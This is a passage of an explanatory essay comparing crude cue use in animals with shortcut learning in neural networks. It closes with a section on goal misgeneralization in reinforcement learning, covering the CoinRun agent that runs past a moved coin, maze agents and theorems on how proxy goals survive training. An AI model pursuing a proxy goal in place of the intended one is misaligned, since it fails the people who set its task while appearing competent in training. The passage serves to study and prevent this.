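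Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that simple phenotypes tend to have much larger neutral sets. They compare mutation to a monkey at a keyboard. If the monkey is typing plain text, a thousand digits of 010101… are as unlikely as any other thousand characters. If it is typing computer programs, a command of 21 characters can print the whole sequence, so the monkey is far more likely to produce it. In general, the chance that a random genotype produces phenotype $x$ has an upper limit of

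$$P(x) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b}$$

where $\tilde K(x)$ estimates the length of the shortest description of $x$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the system. Each further unit of complexity lowers the limit by the same factor.

Johnston and colleagues counted genotypes using a model in which square tiles stick together to form flat shapes, much as proteins assemble into larger complexes. A genome is a string of bits that specifies up to 16 kinds of tile and which sides bind to which. They generated 100 million random genomes, assembled the shape each one encoded, and recorded how often each shape appeared. They measured a shape's complexity by the number of different binding sides in the shortest genome they could find for it. Simple shapes were many orders of magnitude more frequent than complex ones.

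The researchers then let populations of 100 genomes evolve and gave the highest fitness to any shape made of 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes. The 17 most symmetrical are about one in a million, but they made up about 30 percent of the shapes that took over a population. Since all the 16-tile shapes were equally fit, selection can't have caused the excess of symmetrical ones.

Natural molecules show a similar pattern. Among 34,287 protein complexes, the common arrangements were mostly simple and symmetrical. The folds that were more common among random short RNA sequences also tended to be more common in a database of natural ones, with a correlation of 0.71. In a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 adjustable quantities, random settings produced the natural behaviour more often than any other, and that behaviour was also the simplest. Johnston and colleagues also cite evidence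 of a bias toward simple outputs in neural networks.

Nobody has counted the genotypes that produce a given behavioural rule, but an invented example shows how such a count would work. Suppose that ten genetic sites, each with two versions, determine how a bird recognises eggs. A rule based on size needs particular versions at three sites, which leaves seven free to vary, so 2⁷ or 128 genotypes produce it. A rule based on size and speckling needs particular versions at six sites, so only 16 genotypes produce it, and random mutation produces the size rule about eight times as often. If the size rule raises fitness by 1 percent and the combined rule by 1.2 percent, the size rule will become established first about 87 percent of the time.

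After that, the combined rule still has an advantage of about 0.2 percent, and selection should eventually establish it. So a bias in which rules mutation produces can explain why a crude rule came first, but it can explain the crude rule's persistence only if something else holds back its replacement. For example, the remaining advantage may be too small to overcome drift, or the steps between the two rules may be harmful.

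There are two further reasons for caution. First, Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that many genes affect, and much of behaviour is probably like that. Second, a trait that is simple to describe may be hard to build. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer note that insects judge the size of a nectar meal with stretch receptors whose response is not proportional to volume, although a proportional response would be easier to describe.

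To identify this bias, researchers would compare many lineages that independently evolved a detector, in cases where simple and complex detectors work equally well. They would also need to know which detectors random mutation produces without selection. If simple detectors predominate to a similar degree among the lineages and among the mutants, selection is not needed to explain why they are common.

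### How few cues can beat many

So far, the better detector has always been the one that uses more information. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer review a case in which using less information gives better answers. Their example is Take The Best, a rule for choosing between two options, such as deciding which of two German cities is larger. The available cues include whether a city has a university and whether it has a team in the top football league. A cue's *validity* is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs in which the two cities differ on it. The rule has three steps:

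1. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
2. If they differ, choose the city that the cue favours and ignore everything else.
3. If they don't differ, go to the next most valid cue, and guess if no cues are left.

A test with 83 cities and nine cues compared Take The Best with other methods, including multiple regression, which gives every cue a weight, and two elaborate methods for growing decision trees. A program fitted each method to some of the cities, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 1,000 random selections. When the learning sample was small, Take The Best was nearly always more accurate than the decision trees. It was also competitive with multiple regression, both in this test and on 19 other real data sets.

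The other methods did worse partly because they *overfitted*, which means that they treated accidents of the sample as if they were general patterns. A standard approximation shows when this makes a cue harmful. Suppose that a cue, unrelated to the others, accounts for an amount $c$ of the variance in what we want to predict, and that random noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Leaving the cue out adds $c$ to the average squared error. Including it means estimating its weight from $n$ examples, which adds about $\sigma^2/n$. The cue therefore improves predictions only if

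$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{c}$$

A cue that accounts for 2 percent as much variance as the noise makes predictions worse until there are about 50 examples to learn from, even if checking it takes no time or energy. In an economic explanation, by contrast, the extra cue would make the animal's judgments more accurate, but the animal saves resources by not using it.

A rule can avoid overfitting without ignoring cues. One that uses every cue, weights them equally and counts how many favour each option also did at least as well as regression across the 20 data sets. Neither this rule nor Take The Best has to estimate precise weights. Take The Best also sometimes loses nothing by stopping early. For example, if three cues deserve weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the second and third together can never outweigh the first.

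Honeybees choosing among model flowers similarly decide by colour only if the odours match, and by shape only if both odour and colour match. Yet all three cues are available by the time a bee is close enough to smell the flower. Ant colonies choosing a nest site don't follow this pattern, since even the least important cue could change their decision.

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer concede that they compared a limited set of methods, and that some complex ones also guard against overfitting. They add that animals may live in more predictable conditions than people do, which would reduce the advantage of simple rules. Inherited responses are also protected against overfitting, because selection has in effect sampled the encounters of many generations. The overfitting argument therefore applies best to responses that an animal learns from a few examples. Researchers could test it by making an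 extra cue obvious and effortless to use, and varying how much experience each animal gets. If animals ignore the cue at first but use it once they have enough experience to judge it, the risk of overfitting is a good explanation for their reliance on simpler cues.

### Whether selection favours accurate perception at all

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that we should expect perception to be inaccurate. In his *interface theory*, what an animal perceives is like an icon on a computer desktop, which helps the user but looks nothing like the file. An essay on the website Edge cites supernormal stimuli, mimicry and mating errors to support this view. If the theory is right, an animal's reliance on a crude cue needs no special explanation.

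Much of the support for the theory comes from simulations. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) set up "interface games" in which different ways of perceiving compete. A version with eleven amounts of some resource shows why more accurate perception can do worse. Suppose the payoffs, from the smallest amount to the largest, are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, and an animal can see only red or green. If it sees the five smallest amounts as red and the rest as green, it should choose green, which gives an average payoff of 11. If it sees the five middle amounts as green and the rest as red, green gives an average of 17.6. An animal that sees the second way does better, even though it can't tell small amounts from large ones.

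Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, present a theorem to the same effect. Their example has three foods and two sensory signals:

| | Payoff | Chance of this food given signal 1 | Chance of this food given signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 1 | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Food 2 | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| Food 3 | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |
| Average payoff | | 5 | 6.6 |

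An organism using the "Truth" strategy assumes that each signal comes from its most probable source. It takes signal 1 to mean food 2 and signal 2 to mean food 3, so it chooses signal 1 and gets 5 on average. An organism using the "Fitness-only" strategy compares the signals' average payoffs, chooses signal 2 and gets 6.6. According to the theorem, with $n$ possible signals and randomly chosen payoffs and probabilities, Fitness-only drives out Truth with a probability of at least $(n-3)/(n-1)$, which is 78 percent for 10 signals and 98 percent for 100.

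The proof derives this figure by treating the two strategies' top-ranked signals as unrelated. In nature, similar states of the world usually have similar payoffs, so the strategies should agree more often.

The theorem's definition of truth is a more serious problem. Fitness-only uses the correct probability of every food, so it needs at least as much accurate information as Truth does. Truth loses because it considers only the most likely possibility. The mammal in the grass would make the same mistake if it treated a rustle as wind whenever wind was the more likely source. With a d′ of 1 and predators behind one rustle in 20, it would ignore more than 99 percent of predators. The theorem is a good argument for weighing payoffs, as signal detection theory does, but it doesn't show that selection favours false perceptions.

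The philosopher Jonathan Cohen argued that a perception tuned to fitness is an accurate perception of payoffs. Hoffman responds to this and other criticisms in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019). Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* objects that the simulations confuse perception with behaviour, because what a simulated animal sees determines what it does.

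In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) kept the eleven amounts and two colours but gave their simulated animals several tasks, each with its own payoffs. An animal could choose red for one task and green for another, but it could not change which amounts looked red. They called its perception *veridical*, or true to the world, if a single boundary separated the red amounts from the green ones. Only about 1 percent of the possible colourings meet that condition.

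Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks, with 1,000 animals evolving for 1,500 generations. Veridical perception won in 8 percent of simulations with one task, 12 percent with five, most with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000. The tasks in these runs were often alike. When the researchers made two tasks very different, veridical perception won every time.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general version. If an animal uses the same perceptions for every task, selection preserves the distinctions that matter to at least some of its tasks, as far as its capacity allows. Suppose that two states of the world occur with frequencies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and have payoffs $f_1$ and $f_2$, which vary from task to task. If the animal perceives them as the same, the average squared error in its estimates of payoff rises by

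$$\frac{\pi_1\pi_2}{\pi_1+\pi_2}\,\times\,\text{average of }(f_1-f_2)^2$$

When one state is much rarer than the other, the fraction is close to the rarer state's frequency. An animal with only a few distinct perceptions should therefore confuse common things with rare ones, which agrees with the earlier argument about rare misleading stimuli.

These replies defend accuracy only in a limited sense. The winners in Berke and colleagues' simulations usually divided the eleven amounts into a lower and an upper half, which is accurate but very crude. The simulations also treated every way of perceiving as equally demanding. The results depend on perception staying the same when goals change, which psychologists dispute. Berke and colleagues also accept that Hoffman's theory may suit animals with few goals, and suggest the dung beetle as a possible example. Crude and distorted cues should therefore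 be most common in senses that serve a single task. Tinbergen's wasps show that an animal can also see well but use very little of what it sees in a particular response.

### A procedure for a new case

1. Reward the animal for telling the target from the misleading stimulus, to check whether its senses are good enough.
2. Estimate how often the animal's ancestors met each stimulus, how much harm each error did and what a finer check would require. Use these figures to predict the animal's threshold and whether the check would have paid, before measuring its natural behaviour.
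3. Change one of these quantities and see whether the behaviour moves in the predicted direction. If it doesn't, reject the economic explanation or add an assumption that someone can test separately.
4. If the animal learns the response, vary its experience while keeping the extra cue free, to check for overfitting.
5. Breed for finer discrimination. Compare the number of offspring that selected and unselected animals raise, both in conditions like those of the past and in present ones.

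| Result of breeding | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Discrimination doesn't improve | Missing variation |
| It improves, but selected animals raise fewer offspring in both conditions | The finer check costs more than it saves |
| They raise fewer offspring in past conditions and more in present ones | Lag |
| They raise more offspring in both conditions | Selection never established the better detector, perhaps because a simpler one arose first or the intermediate stages were harmful |

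In the last case, animals with only slightly improved discrimination can help separate the two possibilities. If they do worse than unselected animals, the intermediate stages were probably the obstacle. For gulls and other animals that breed too slowly for this experiment, researchers have to compare populations and related species that have faced different conditions.

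## Applying the same reasoning to gradient training

Gulls breed too slowly for most of these experiments, but researchers can train hundreds of neural networks from scratch, set exactly how often a cue misleads, and check which feature each network ends up using. Networks therefore allow much stricter tests of the reasoning about trade-offs, provided each quantity in that reasoning has a counterpart in training.

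### Matching the quantities

| For an animal | For a network |
|---|---|
| Average payoff, which selection raises | Average loss, which training lowers |
| The conditions in which the response evolved | The training distribution |
| Misleading stimuli | Distinguishing cases |
| The price of finer discrimination | Whatever makes a feature slow to learn or long to describe |

The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of situations a network meets in training. A *proxy feature* occurs with the intended target in training but can occur without it elsewhere, as grass can occur without cows. Researchers often call such a feature a shortcut, and a network's reliance on it *shortcut learning*. A *distinguishing case* is a training example or situation in which following the proxy gives a worse result than following the target, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach. Without any such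 photographs, a network that responds to grass can reach the same loss as one that responds to cows.

The reasoning about unequal harms also applies to gradient training. If a programmer makes a missed cow count a hundred times as much as a false alarm, the trained network will report cows more readily. As with the mammal in the grass, this moves the threshold but does little to improve the network's ability to tell cows from other things.

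The burden of discrimination has a less obvious counterpart in gradient training. A large network usually has spare capacity, and using some of it to detect cows adds nothing to the loss. But some features take longer to learn than others, and some take more bits to describe. Description length matters because of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simple functions when several would fit. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work arguing that many of a network's possible weight settings produce simple functions, so training is more likely to find one. This resembles the argument about simple phenotypes in the previous section.

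This comparison needs only the arithmetic to match. Whether evolution and training are alike in other ways is a separate dispute.

### Why the pressure to learn the target fades

Classifiers usually train on the *cross-entropy loss*, which is $-\ln p$ for an example whose correct label the network gives probability $p$. Each example pushes the network's output toward the correct label with a strength of $1-p$. At the start of training, $p$ and the push are both about 0.5. Once $p$ reaches 0.999, the push is 500 times weaker, regardless of which feature raised $p$.

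Suppose a very simple network computes a score by adding contributions from grass and the cow, and the grass signal is three times as strong as the cow signal. Both weights start at zero. Training raises each weight in proportion to its signal, and a contribution is the weight times the signal, so grass contributes nine times as much as the cow. When the total score reaches 10, the network assigns its answer a probability above 99.99 percent, and 9 of the 10 points come from grass. If the photographs had contained no information about grass, the same amount of training would have raised the cow's contribution to about 7.7 instead of 1. A photograph of a cow on a beach scores −8, because the missing grass counts against a cow, and the network assigns a probability near zero to a cow being present.

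*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

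$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening one feature weakens the network's response to the other. This has been proved for two features of unequal strength whose learning is slightly linked, in a network so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights.

They also showed the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved bands of points. When the bands overlapped slightly from left to right, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers moved the bands just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Neither longer training nor several standard methods for preventing overfitting changed this.

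Cases that separate the cue from the target can restore the pressure on the network to change. Suppose one training photograph in a thousand shows a cow on a beach. When the simple network's score for ordinary photographs is 10, the beach photograph pushes with a strength of nearly 1, while the other 999 together push with a strength of about 0.05. But a larger network might correct the mistake either by learning to detect cows or by memorising that particular beach.

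### Relying on the cue and memorising its mistakes

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a set of images with two competing features, a handwritten digit and a small photograph below it. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 percent accuracy.

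Four kinds of network trained on 50,000 images that each combined a digit with a photograph relied entirely on the digits. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. A cost-benefit account predicts this, because the digit always indicated the correct label in training and the photograph could add almost nothing.

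Another of their experiments, which is harder to explain, used artificial data with one simple feature and 49 complex ones. The simple feature gave no information about a tenth of the examples, so a network using it alone could be at most 95 percent accurate. On each complex feature, the two classes alternated in seven bands, but any one of these features was enough to classify every example correctly. Networks trained only on the complex features reached 100 percent accuracy on new examples. Networks trained on all 50 features relied exclusively on the simple one and reached only about 95 percent.

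Accuracy on the training examples was 98 to 99.9 percent. The networks had probably memorised most of the examples that the simple feature could not classify. This removed the pressure to learn a better feature but did not improve performance on new examples. Neither changing the training settings nor combining several networks helped.

### Counting the bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, proposed a way to calculate when a network should switch to the better feature. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of images that they already have. You could first send a model that predicts the labels, then send whatever extra information they need to correct its predictions. The *description length* is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to state the data given that model:

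$$\text{total bits} = L(\text{model}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label of image $i$. A confident and correct prediction adds almost nothing to the sum, while a prediction that assigns the correct label a probability of 1/2 adds one bit.

The hypothesis is that a trained network ends up with roughly the model that makes this total smallest. A model based on a simple cue has a short description but makes more mistakes. The first term stays the same as the data grow, while the second grows with the number of examples, $N$. Setting the totals for the two models equal gives the point where the target model becomes the shorter choice:

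$$N^* = \frac{L(\text{target model}) - L(\text{cue model})}{\text{bits saved per example}}$$

If the cue is wrong in a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples and the target model is always right, the bits saved per example are

$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

Suppose that the target model takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the cue model. The crossover then depends on how often the cue is wrong:

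| How often the cue is wrong | Bits saved per example | Examples needed before the target model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 | About 2,500 |
| 5% | 0.29 | About 7,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | About 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | About 175,000 |
| Never | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the network keeps the cue for good, because the target model has a longer description and corrects no mistakes.

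This can also explain the seven-band experiment. A network that uses only the simple feature has to guess at even odds on a tenth of the examples, so switching to a complex feature saves 0.1 bits per example. Suppose a network needs 10,000 examples to learn the bands on their own and can only guess until then. The complex model then takes about 10,000 bits to describe, so switching to it shortens the total description only after about 100,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, the network would have more than enough data to learn the complex feature, but the simple one would still give a shorter total description.

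### The coloured-digit experiment

To test the hypothesis, Marty and colleagues had to measure each model's length in bits before seeing which feature a network would choose. They trained networks on images in which only one feature was informative and recorded how well each network predicted new labels as its training set grew. A model's length is the total extra loss that accumulates before the predictions stop improving, so a simple model is one that a network can learn from few examples.

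The networks then had to judge whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one setting, the digit's shape always predicted the right answer, while its colour, red or green, predicted it 75 percent of the time. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more.

The researchers varied how reliable and how complex the features were. For each combination, they compared the predicted crossover with the observed one, the amount of data at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. The correlation between the two was 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee, because every prediction could be wrong by the same factor.

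This is a better test than most animal studies because the researchers measured each feature's description length separately instead of inferring it from the final behaviour. Its main weakness is its small scale. Estimating a description length requires training networks repeatedly, so the experiment used small images and networks with only two hidden layers. The networks also shifted gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

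A second setting shows that more data doesn't always lead networks to learn the intended target. The researchers flipped 15 percent of the labels, so that the digit gave the right answer only 85 percent of the time. They also added one of 100 pixel patterns along the edge of each image. Red went with one label for half of the patterns and with the other label for the rest, so a network that had memorised the patterns could work out the label from the colour. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on the digit, but with more data, they switched to the patterns, which would be useless on images with unfamiliar edges.

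The crossover formula also applies here. A model that uses the patterns saves about 0.61 bits per image over one that uses the digit, so enough images will make up for its greater length. Training moves a network toward whatever best predicts the labels in the training distribution, which may not be what the people who chose the labels intended.

### A price paid once and a price paid for ever

The formula shows that a network, unlike an animal, needs the 2,000 extra bits only once, however many examples it has. That is 0.29 bits per example over 7,000 examples and 0.011 over 175,000. With more data, rarer mistakes are therefore enough to justify learning the target.

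Better eyes need upkeep in every generation, so the break-even point doesn't change with time. In the earlier example, a finer check was worthwhile only if more than 6.3 percent of cue-bearing objects were misleading, whether after a thousand generations or a million. More time may supply a missing mutation, but selection will remove the resulting detector if its upkeep outweighs its benefit. For a network that needs 2,000 extra bits for the finer check, the threshold falls as the number of examples grows, from 5 percent at 7,000 examples to 0.1 percent at 175,000 and about 0.001 percent at 10 million.

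An engineer can therefore overcome a small difference in reliability by collecting more data, while an animal that has evolved for longer under the same conditions may be no closer to a better detector. We shouldn't expect a large, well-trained network to be as easy to fool as a gull just because both started with a crude cue. But more data doesn't help if the cue is never wrong in training.

The number of different examples matters, not how long the network trains on them. Going through the same 7,000 photographs ten times reveals no new mistakes and gives the network more chances to memorise the old ones. This is consistent with what Pezeshki and colleagues found when they trained their network for longer.

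Some training methods also add something like upkeep. *Weight decay*, for example, penalizes large weights. A fixed penalty added to the average loss stays the same size as the dataset grows, so a feature that seldom improves predictions may never reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty on the weights it needs. Unlike an animal, though, an engineer can remove the penalty.

### When common features keep their advantage

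Gradient starvation depends on the cross-entropy loss, but networks trained on other losses also rely on shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain this using the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel divides what a network has to learn into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with its own speed of learning. After a training time $t$, the share of the error that remains in pattern $i$ is

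$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has an eigenvalue ten times as large as another's, then when only 1 percent of its error remains, 63 percent of the other's still does.

Lim and colleagues analysed a linear network trained on clustered data. Patterns that correspond to large clusters have larger eigenvalues. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, these photographs form a large cluster, and the network learns that cluster's typical features first.

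The advantage can last after training has finished. In the simplest version, the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at a distance of 1 from the origin, and each has the same variance $\sigma^2$. With a squared-error loss, the final weight on the direction of a cluster containing a share $\pi_k$ of the examples is

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k}$$

Suppose that 45 percent of the examples are cows on grass and 5 percent are cows elsewhere. If the variance is 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the common cluster has about five times as much influence on the output. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and the advantage nearly disappears. The proxy's advantage therefore comes both from being common and from the variation among examples of the same kind.

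This result limits a remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed, a penalty on large outputs. The penalty prevents the network from becoming so confident that the push from its examples vanishes, and it restored the use of both positions in their small network. But Lim and colleagues proved that a very strong penalty gives the same boundary between classes as the squared-error loss, which can still favour the shortcut, so starvation is only part of the explanation.

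The proofs apply to linear networks. Lim and colleagues also tested a standard image network, ResNet-18, on photographs of birds and of celebrities. They found that its shortcuts were a closer match than the correct labels to the patterns it learns quickly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they identified the shortcuts by inspecting the network's predictions, and any labels a network has learned to predict are likely to match the patterns it learns quickly.

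### Batches and the order of examples

How a network is trained can affect which feature it learns, but the description-length calculation ignores this. *Full-batch* training uses all the examples at every step, while *mini-batch* training uses a small random sample. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that full-batch training favours shortcuts, while mini-batch training favours core features, which always give the right label.

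They borrowed a model from evolutionary biology and treated each training example as a player with two strategies. It can push the network to develop a part that detects the shortcut or one that detects the core feature. The example's payoff is how much its own loss falls. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and a few examples switch at random.

The game has two stable outcomes: either every example supports the shortcut or every example supports the core feature. Because a network tends to learn the shortcut first, the shortcut is the safer strategy in a mixed population, and full-batch training ends with every example supporting it. With small random batches, examples that support the core feature sometimes fall in the same batch and reinforce one another, which can shift the whole population to the core feature.

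The proof makes the strong assumptions that the network already contains separate parts for the two features and that the two strategies push in perpendicular directions with equal strength. Li and colleagues found some support for separate parts in a small network trained on coloured digits, where three neurons in the last layer carried information about the digit and a different neuron carried information about colour.

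The evidence for the main prediction is suggestive but limited. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90 percent of the time, full-batch training reached 97.10 percent accuracy on new images and mini-batch training reached 98.06 percent. The colours were just as informative in the new images, so this small difference is weak evidence of which feature the networks used. A more relevant plot, showing how each image affected the weights, grouped the images by colour after full-batch training and by digit after mini-batch training.

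Small batches are not enough to prevent shortcuts, since ordinary mini-batch training also produces them. Small batches may help only when the training data include examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label. In Li and colleagues' data, colour indicated the wrong label for a tenth of the images, whereas the digits in Shah and colleagues' combined images always indicated the right one.

The order of the examples can matter too. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 207 people learned to classify drawings of bugs. One feature gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Both the people and small networks given the same task showed a simplicity bias. When the exceptions gradually became more common, the odds of progressing from the simple rule to the rule with its exceptions were 2.23 times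 the odds under the other two schedules. The estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 4.24), but a theory based only on the number of examples would predict no effect of order.

### Making a network use the harder feature

Researchers can remove the easy feature to test whether a network can learn the harder one. Shah and colleagues deleted the easy feature from the data. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, restricted the network instead of changing the data.

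Yunis used the same combination of digits and photographs. After training a small network, he identified the three directions in each layer's input that its weights amplified most. He then trained a new network that could not use those directions, and repeated the process many times. The first network relied entirely on the digits, and swapping them between the classes made nearly all its answers wrong. In later rounds, swapping the photographs made the networks wrong more than 60 percent of the time.

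So a small network can learn the harder feature from these data, even though the easy one is always present and never wrong, but only when something prevents it from using the easy one. Networks trained in the ordinary way still relied completely on the digits, as did those trained with Muon, a newer method that might have been expected to make better use of weak features. The later networks also made more errors overall, because the photographs are harder to classify. Yunis found that the technique failed on larger image networks, so it is not yet a general remedy.

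### Real images and pretrained networks

Most of these experiments use artificial data, but shortcuts can also reduce accuracy on real images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that depend on fine texture, such as classifying fabrics or microscope images of tissue. Networks relied mainly on a few gradual changes in brightness across the image, such as shading. Removing these from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10 percent on test images of the same kind as the training images. As in the seven-band experiment, the networks had therefore been relying on the less useful feature even when the kind of image had not changed between training and testing.

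Accuracy on altered images rose by up to 40 percent, but that figure was for images with artificial fog, which mainly changes the brightness patterns that the researchers had removed. Blurring destroys fine detail but does little harm to a network that relies on shading, and the results on blurred images were mixed.

A bias toward simple features can help a model recognise everyday objects. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the strength of this bias in CLIP models, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. Models with a stronger bias performed better on images from unfamiliar sources but were less resistant to tiny changes designed to cause errors. The two studies are compatible if broad shapes are reliable evidence of an object but poor evidence of a fabric.

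The CLIP models had also undergone *pretraining*, meaning they had learned from a large, varied collection of data before anyone adapted them to a particular task. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, because the network already contains much of what it needs to detect them. Existing structures can similarly make a new sense easier to evolve, as in the jellyfish *Aglantha*.

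If pretraining reduced the extra description from 2,000 bits to 200, a network would drop a cue that was wrong 5 percent of the time after about 700 examples instead of 7,000. It would still keep a cue that was never wrong. But if pretraining made the target model shorter than the cue model, the network would learn the target even if no example distinguished it from the cue. A network that already detects cows well might need only a few bits to link that ability to a new label.

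Pretraining can also make the cue easier to learn, so whether pretraining helps overall depends on what the network learned earlier. Şirin and colleagues found that pretrained models could still rely on brightness patterns as a shortcut. Large pretrained models sometimes avoided this, but they needed much more computation and could be less accurate than a small network trained from scratch on images without the shortcut.

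## How many distinguishing cases it takes to dislodge a proxy goal

A classifier that responds to grass gives one wrong answer per photograph, but an agent that takes many actions in a row can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes. Training adjusts the agent's network so that the agent earns more reward on average. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. A *proxy goal* leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere, so an agent that pursues one can earn almost full reward until conditions change.

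### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it behaves as if it had a different goal. When an agent simply dies or gets stuck, the failure is one of capability.

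A well-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2 percent of levels made agents far less likely to run past the coin, and larger percentages helped more.

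The success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent can pick up a coin in passing without aiming for it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent.

The distinguishing cases do not have to cover every possibility. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level later went for coins placed anywhere. Mazes required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a region around the top right corner, and the mouse kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

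Identifying which proxy an agent has learned can also be hard. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

### When a proxy is good enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how rare distinguishing cases must be for a proxy goal to survive training in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call each configuration of the environment, such as one maze, a *level*. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the highest possible reward on the true goal by more than a chosen amount, $C$.

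Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share when the agent is in use, and let total reward run from 0 to 1. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose that it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. According to their first theorem, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best reward in use.

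The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

For example, suppose 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, the proxy policy loses 0.8 in each of them, and 90 percent of levels are distinguishing once the agent is in use.

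| Policy | Reward in a non-distinguishing level | Reward in a distinguishing level | Average in training | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the proxy | 1 | 0.2 | 0.992 | 0.28 |

If training can stop at any average of 0.98 or more, it could stop at either the proxy policy or the one that follows the target. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it will happen, because it includes no assumption about which policy a network is more likely to learn. The tolerance acts much like genetic drift in a small population, where a real advantage can be too small to decide the outcome.

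The example also shows that the loss in each distinguishing level matters as well as their frequency. If the average loss is $L$, a policy that always follows the proxy is acceptable whenever

$$\alpha L \le \varepsilon$$

Raising $\alpha$ above this limit isn't guaranteed to dislodge the proxy goal. If $\alpha$ rose to 5 percent in the example, a policy that always followed the proxy would lose 0.04, which is too much. But a policy that followed it in only half of the distinguishing levels would lose 0.02, which is still acceptable.

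### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simulated mazes with a mouse as the agent. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and touching either the cheese or the dish ended the episode. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good policy. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key was mostly a waste of time.

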